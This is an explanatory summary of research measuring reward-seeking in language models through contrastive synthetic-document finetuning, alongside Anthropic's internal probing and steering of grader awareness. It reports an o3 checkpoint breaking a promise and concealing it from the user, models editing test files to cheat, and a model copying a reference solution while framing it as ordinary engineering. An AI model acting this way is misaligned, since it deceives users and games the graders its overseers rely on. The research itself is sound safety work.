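Suppose a model learns that its grader rewards list comprehensions and starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users also like comprehensions and be trying to please the users. The researchers call this inference *belief transfer*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, adds that the documents might simply have made comprehensions more salient.

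The first version of the experiment failed because of belief transfer, in which a model applies what it learns about one authority's preferences to another. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test could not show whom a model was trying to please.

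*Contrastive SDF* avoids the problem by finetuning one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and a rival prefers for-loops, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader over the rival.

The three rivals are *LLM users*, the worldwide community of programmers who use AI assistants; *OpenAI Leadership*, which stands for the developer; and EU law, a control that the researchers expected to matter little to a model writing code. They gave both sides of each conflict the same number of documents and almost exactly the same amount of text.

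### From a rate gap to log-odds

Take the copy that believes the grader prefers feature $f$, and let $p_G$ be the share of its programs that have $f$. Let $p_D$ be the same share for the copy that believes the rival prefers $f$. The *rate gap* is

$$p_G - p_D$$

It is positive if the model follows the grader more than the rival, negative if it follows the rival more, and zero if it follows neither or both equally.

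Rates have a ceiling and a floor, so a model that already uses comprehensions 95% of the time can increase its use by at most five points, however much it wants to please. The researchers therefore usually report the gap in *log-odds*:

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{p_G}{1-p_G} - \ln\frac{p_D}{1-p_D}$$

On the log-odds scale, a rise from 1% to 10% counts as 2.4 and a rise from 50% to 59% as 0.36, although both are nine percentage points. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the researchers add one imaginary program with the feature and one without it to every count.

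A simplified model helps to interpret the gap. Suppose the model's usual taste contributes $b$ to the log-odds of using $f$, the grader's preference shifts them by $g$ in its direction, and the rival's preference shifts them by $d$ in the opposite direction. Then

$$\Delta_f = (b + g - d) - (b - g + d) = 2(g - d)$$

The model's usual preferences cancel out, so the gap is the difference between the grader's influence and the rival's. It can grow because the grader's influence has increased or because the rival's has declined.

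### Breaking a promise to finish a task

The researchers trained copies of an early and a late checkpoint from the o3 run on two sets of documents about honesty. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set reverses this.

They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only with a particular file-editing tool. To get the access rights it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool, so it could not both keep the promise and finish the task.

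| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Rate gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

At the late checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were 6.7 (0.87/0.13) under one belief and 0.10 (0.09/0.91) under the other. The gap of 4.2 is the difference between the natural logarithms of these odds, 1.90 and −2.31. Changing the belief multiplied the odds by about 68 at the late checkpoint but only about 2 at the early one.

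In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It then made a promise, broke it and did not tell the user.

The rates before finetuning complicate the comparison. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate. The late checkpoint was already breaking most of its promises before finetuning. Documents saying that the grader rewarded completion left that rate nearly unchanged, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. Promise-breaking almost stopped when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty.

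Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents lowered the rates by making honesty and promises more salient. That would not explain the gap between the two copies, but it does mean neither copy's rate is a good estimate of how the original model behaves.

The result also held in the Log Falsification test, where the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. But both tests resemble the situations in the documents, so they do not show how much a belief about the grader would affect the model's honesty in unrelated situations.

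### The trend across 14 coding evaluations

For the three style preferences, the researchers tested four checkpoints from the same run. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions. Each copy wrote code in 14 evaluations. Four of these were the main coding tests, and the other ten placed a small programming job inside a conflict related to alignment. In one of those ten, the model had to write a report that, if accurate, would ground an airline's planes. The researchers scored only the style of the code.

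On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three rivals. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law were flat or changed much less. The table gives the estimated probability that each grader gap was larger at the late checkpoint:

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
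| Broken promises | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. In the ten evaluations with alignment conflicts, the probability exceeded 0.95 in 20 of 30 comparisons. Among the control pairs, the gap between users and EU law also probably grew, with an average probability of 0.980, but the change was small. These probabilities measure confidence in the direction of a change, not its size.

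They also overstate that confidence, because they allow for chance variation in the programs each copy wrote but not for variation between finetuning runs, and each copy came from a single run. To check the method's stability, the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the rates stayed within six points of each other. But any two of the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so completely new documents would probably produce more variation.

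Training did not simply increase the influence of every authority equally, because the increases would then have cancelled out in every gap. An equal decline in the influence of the three rivals is harder to rule out, since it would widen all three grader gaps and leave the control pairs flat, as observed. But EU law probably had little influence to lose, so the grader's growing lead over it suggests that the grader's own influence increased.

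### Better memory or more reward-seeking?

When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly, so better memory of the documents probably does not explain why the late checkpoint followed the grader more. However, the checkpoints used this knowledge unevenly in the programming tasks. In the ten evaluations with alignment conflicts, about 1% of the longest fifth of reasoning texts mentioned a preference from the documents at the early checkpoint, compared with about 11% at the late one.

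To control for this, the researchers looked only at answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference. The average grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers in each of those ten evaluations, and none in several. It may also select for the tendency being studied, because a model is more likely to mention its grader's preference if it is going to follow it.

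The checkpoints also almost never mentioned what the rivals wanted. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that graders favour single quotation marks and used them, without mentioning that the leadership prefers double ones. The contrastive design rules out belief transfer only if the model's knowledge of the rival's preference affects its choice. A model that remembers only the grader's preference could still assume that everyone shares it. The promise-breaking transcript is better evidence of a real conflict because the model recalled what both sides wanted.

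Other explanations have less support. The trend persisted when the researchers compared answers of similar length and when they used raw rates instead of log-odds. The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the decline was similar for all four authorities. Alternatively, a model that is better at programming may associate code more strongly with graders than with users or executives. Setting the grader against Python's official style guide would test this, but the researchers have not done so.

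### The same conflict in a prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tried the easier method of stating the two preferences in the prompt and then swapping them. When they told a model whom to please, it adopted the style that authority preferred. Without such an instruction, both o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late checkpoint did not lean further than the early one, and in many comparisons it leaned less.

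The researchers trust the finetuning result more, partly because they expected reward-seeking to rise during training and only the finetuning method showed a rise. This reason is weak, because the experiment was meant to test whether reward-seeking rises. Their other reasons are better. The late checkpoint reasoned more about the purpose of the test, which makes its response to a stated preference hard to interpret. It was also generally worse at following instructions in prompts, which would reduce its gaps regardless of how much it sought reward.

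### Models with a known authority to please

The case for contrastive SDF therefore depends heavily on how it performs on models with known aims. The researchers made three such models from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One aimed to please users, one the grader and one leadership. To make each model, they gave gpt-oss-120b tasks in which pleasing these three authorities required different responses, told it to serve one of them, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then had it rewrite its reasoning to present pleasing that authority as its own aim, and finetuned it on the results.

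Contrastive SDF identified the right authority for all three models on short Python tasks. In the model trained to please the grader, for example, the gap in comprehension rates between the grader and users was 81 points in the grader's favour. That model and the one trained to please the leadership also gave the expected results in the other three evaluations.

In those three evaluations, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this more to the model than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing model had learned its new aim least reliably. When asked what it optimised for, the user-pleasing model named users in 82% of answers, while the grader-pleasing model named the grader in 99%.

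Training this model to please users moved its gap towards users in all four evaluations. Contrastive SDF therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at determining whom a single model favours. This makes sense because if the documents about the grader are more persuasive than those about users, the bias affects every model tested and largely cancels out when two versions are compared.

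### Models trained to hack their reward

Redwood Research supplied an independent test in the form of two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the files that tested their code. Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original version, using the same documents as before. These are the rate gaps for comprehensions on short Python tasks:

| Model | Grader's lead over users | Average lead over all three rivals |
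|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 29 points | 33 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, reward hacker | 83 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, original | 0 points | 2 points |
| Kimi K2.5, reward hacker | 7 points | 15 points |

The documents never mention editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why the models' coding style became more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research already had the independent impression that gpt-oss-120b was more inclined to reward hack than Kimi, which is consistent with the difference in the gaps. But the difference may also arise because Kimi comes from another company and has weaker associations with an OpenAI grader.

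In three of the four evaluations, both hackers generally favoured the grader more than their original versions did. The exception was Kimi in the broken-promises test. It almost never wrote code that caught errors, whatever its documents said, so that test provides little information about anyone's influence on it.

Yudelson and Ivanov, who also trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to hack rewards, concluded that their models had many tricks but only a weak drive to use them. Both findings can be right, because a model may rarely look for its reward function and still follow its grader's preferences closely once it has learned them.

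When the researchers asked the gpt-oss hacker in a plain chat which style an authority preferred, it gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 cases. In those cases it typically tried to look up the answer in a code repository, on the web or in another source that did not exist.

### What the finetuning can disturb

A contrastive test measures two finetuned copies of a model to draw a conclusion about the original. Højmark and colleagues therefore have to assume that the documents changed the intended beliefs and nothing else that matters. They did not compare the models on a broad set of unrelated prompts before and after finetuning.

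The researchers' own checks showed that SDF had some side effects. The three models with known aims served the right authority in about 70% of test cases before SDF and in between 37% and 46% afterwards. Each model still favoured its own authority by a wide margin, but the measurement had weakened the tendency it was supposed to detect. Some copies also produced garbled text, which the researchers excluded. Including it did not change the trend across the o3 checkpoints.

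A small gap is hard to interpret. The researchers needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked, because models often answered questions about the new beliefs correctly but didn't act on those beliefs when writing code. A new model with no gap might be indifferent to its grader, or it might need different documents or training settings.

A more capable model might also realise that the documents are false. An automated search of about 80,000 answers, followed by manual checks of the most suspicious ones, found only one where a model questioned whether its knowledge of the grader was a "red herring". This result is reassuring about the models tested, but the search cannot detect doubts that a model does not write down.

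Finally, the method cannot distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, because either kind of model would change its style to match its grader's preferences. The two would behave differently once approval no longer served the instrumental reward-seeker's goal, but the experiment includes no such situation.

### Signs of the grader inside Claude

Contrastive SDF is a way to infer a grader's influence from a model's behavior. Anthropic has looked for representations of graders inside its models during training, using a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that turns a network's internal activity at one point in a text into a description in words.

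Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a safety report released with the model, describes a preliminary version of this work. The researchers sampled 50 points from the model's text in each training episode. A classifier based on Claude then judged whether any of the descriptions produced from those points concerned a grader or a scoring rubric. The 5% of episodes that Højmark and colleagues cite are those in which at least one description concerned a grader or rubric even though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

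A second classifier checked for *exploitative* awareness, in which the model adapts its behaviour to game the grader. It found this in 0.5% of all episodes, including some where the prompt did mention grading. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates, because sampling so few points could miss cases of awareness and an inaccurate description could produce false positives.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, gives a fuller analysis, but of a different version of that model from the one released. Anthropic warns that the results could differ significantly. The researchers divided programming environments into those at high and low risk of *grader hacking*, which means exploiting a grader that is itself an AI model. Awareness of the grader was much more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative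 awareness occurred almost only there.

In one episode from the company's wider monitoring, the model found the reference solution to its task in the project's history and copied from it. In its visible reasoning, it presented the copying as ordinary engineering. The decoded description referred to reasoning that "must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'".

Because natural language autoencoders sometimes invent things, the researchers checked the results with a *probe*. They recorded the network's activity after a short phrase about an assistant writing code, and again after versions of the phrase that mentioned training and grading. The difference gave them a direction that represented awareness of a grader. In the high-risk environments, episodes that the autoencoders had flagged also scored higher on the probe.

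A third tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activity into many separate features, found nothing useful. Anthropic suggests the features were missing or its way of interpreting them was inadequate.

Awareness in the high-risk environments rose during training, mostly because of cases where the model merely represented that it would be graded. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also found an increase, but flagged far fewer episodes. The increase agrees with the trend in o3, although a model can represent a grader without obeying it.

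### Suppressing awareness of the grader

Anthropic tested whether the representation affects behaviour by using *steering*, which changes a network's activity while it runs. The researchers pushed the activity away from the direction for grader awareness, gently enough that the quality of the text barely changed.

The model then did less of three things its graders seemed to like: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, advertising its own good conduct and announcing that it was following the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, most of all when the researchers used the direction most specific to exploiting a grader. The overall content of its solutions and the way it built them changed little.

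This is good evidence that a representation of the grader contributed to some rewarded habits. It doesn't show that the model would give up an honest approach to please its grader, as the late o3 checkpoint did. The habits were superficial, and steering removed the model's awareness of a grader but didn't change its beliefs about what that grader wanted.

Suppressing awareness caused no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. An increase would have suggested that the model behaved well only because it expected a grade. The researchers did not test whether strengthening awareness would make the model cheat more.

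They also found little grader awareness in records of the model's real use inside the company, so habits learned for a grader may fade after training. But when they edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common while awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also have been encouraging the habits.

### Why more varied training may not help

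In CoinRun, moving the coin during training reduced goal misgeneralisation because an agent that always ran right then lost reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may fail against reward-seeking. An accurate grader rewards reaching the coin wherever the designers put it, so a model that predicts its grader correctly will go there.

Suppose training consists of 1,000 tasks, each worth a reward of 1. If the grader is always right, a model that does what its designers intend earns 1,000, and so does a model that perfectly predicts what the grader will reward and answers accordingly. The two models give the same answers for different reasons. The training update depends on the answers and their reward, so it cannot penalise the reasons. Adding 1,000 tasks of a new kind doesn't change this as long as the predictions stay correct.

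Errors by the grader make training favour the reward-seeker. If the grader rewards a faulty answer and rejects the right one on 10 tasks, the well-intentioned model earns 990 while the reward-seeker still earns 1,000.

Real models also make mistakes about their graders. If the reward-seeker guesses wrongly on 30 tasks, it earns a reward of 970, and training makes those wrong answers less likely. This could make the model care more about the designers' intentions, but it could equally teach the model to predict the grader better. Hiding the grader's criteria would not reliably help, because the model's best guess about a hidden but accurate grader is that it rewards what the designers want.

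The argument that reward alone may fail to remove reward-seeking doesn't show that training will produce it. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to emerge because tracking the grader earns reward in almost any environment. But if graders are accurate, doing what the designers intend earns reward just as widely, and it may take less computation than modelling a grader. Which strategy develops probably depends a good deal on how often graders make mistakes that a model can anticipate.

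Safety training has a similar problem. Penalising a reward-seeker for lying may teach it that graders dislike lies in that kind of test, without changing how much it cares about graders. As preliminary evidence, the researchers cite earlier anti-scheming training, which generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

Contrastive SDF could help show whether safety training changed what a model cares about or only its beliefs about what graders reward. The grader's lead over users and developers should shrink in the first case, but in the second it should remain once new documents replace those beliefs. The o3 checkpoints in the experiment had not gone through safety training, so this comparison has not yet been made for o3.
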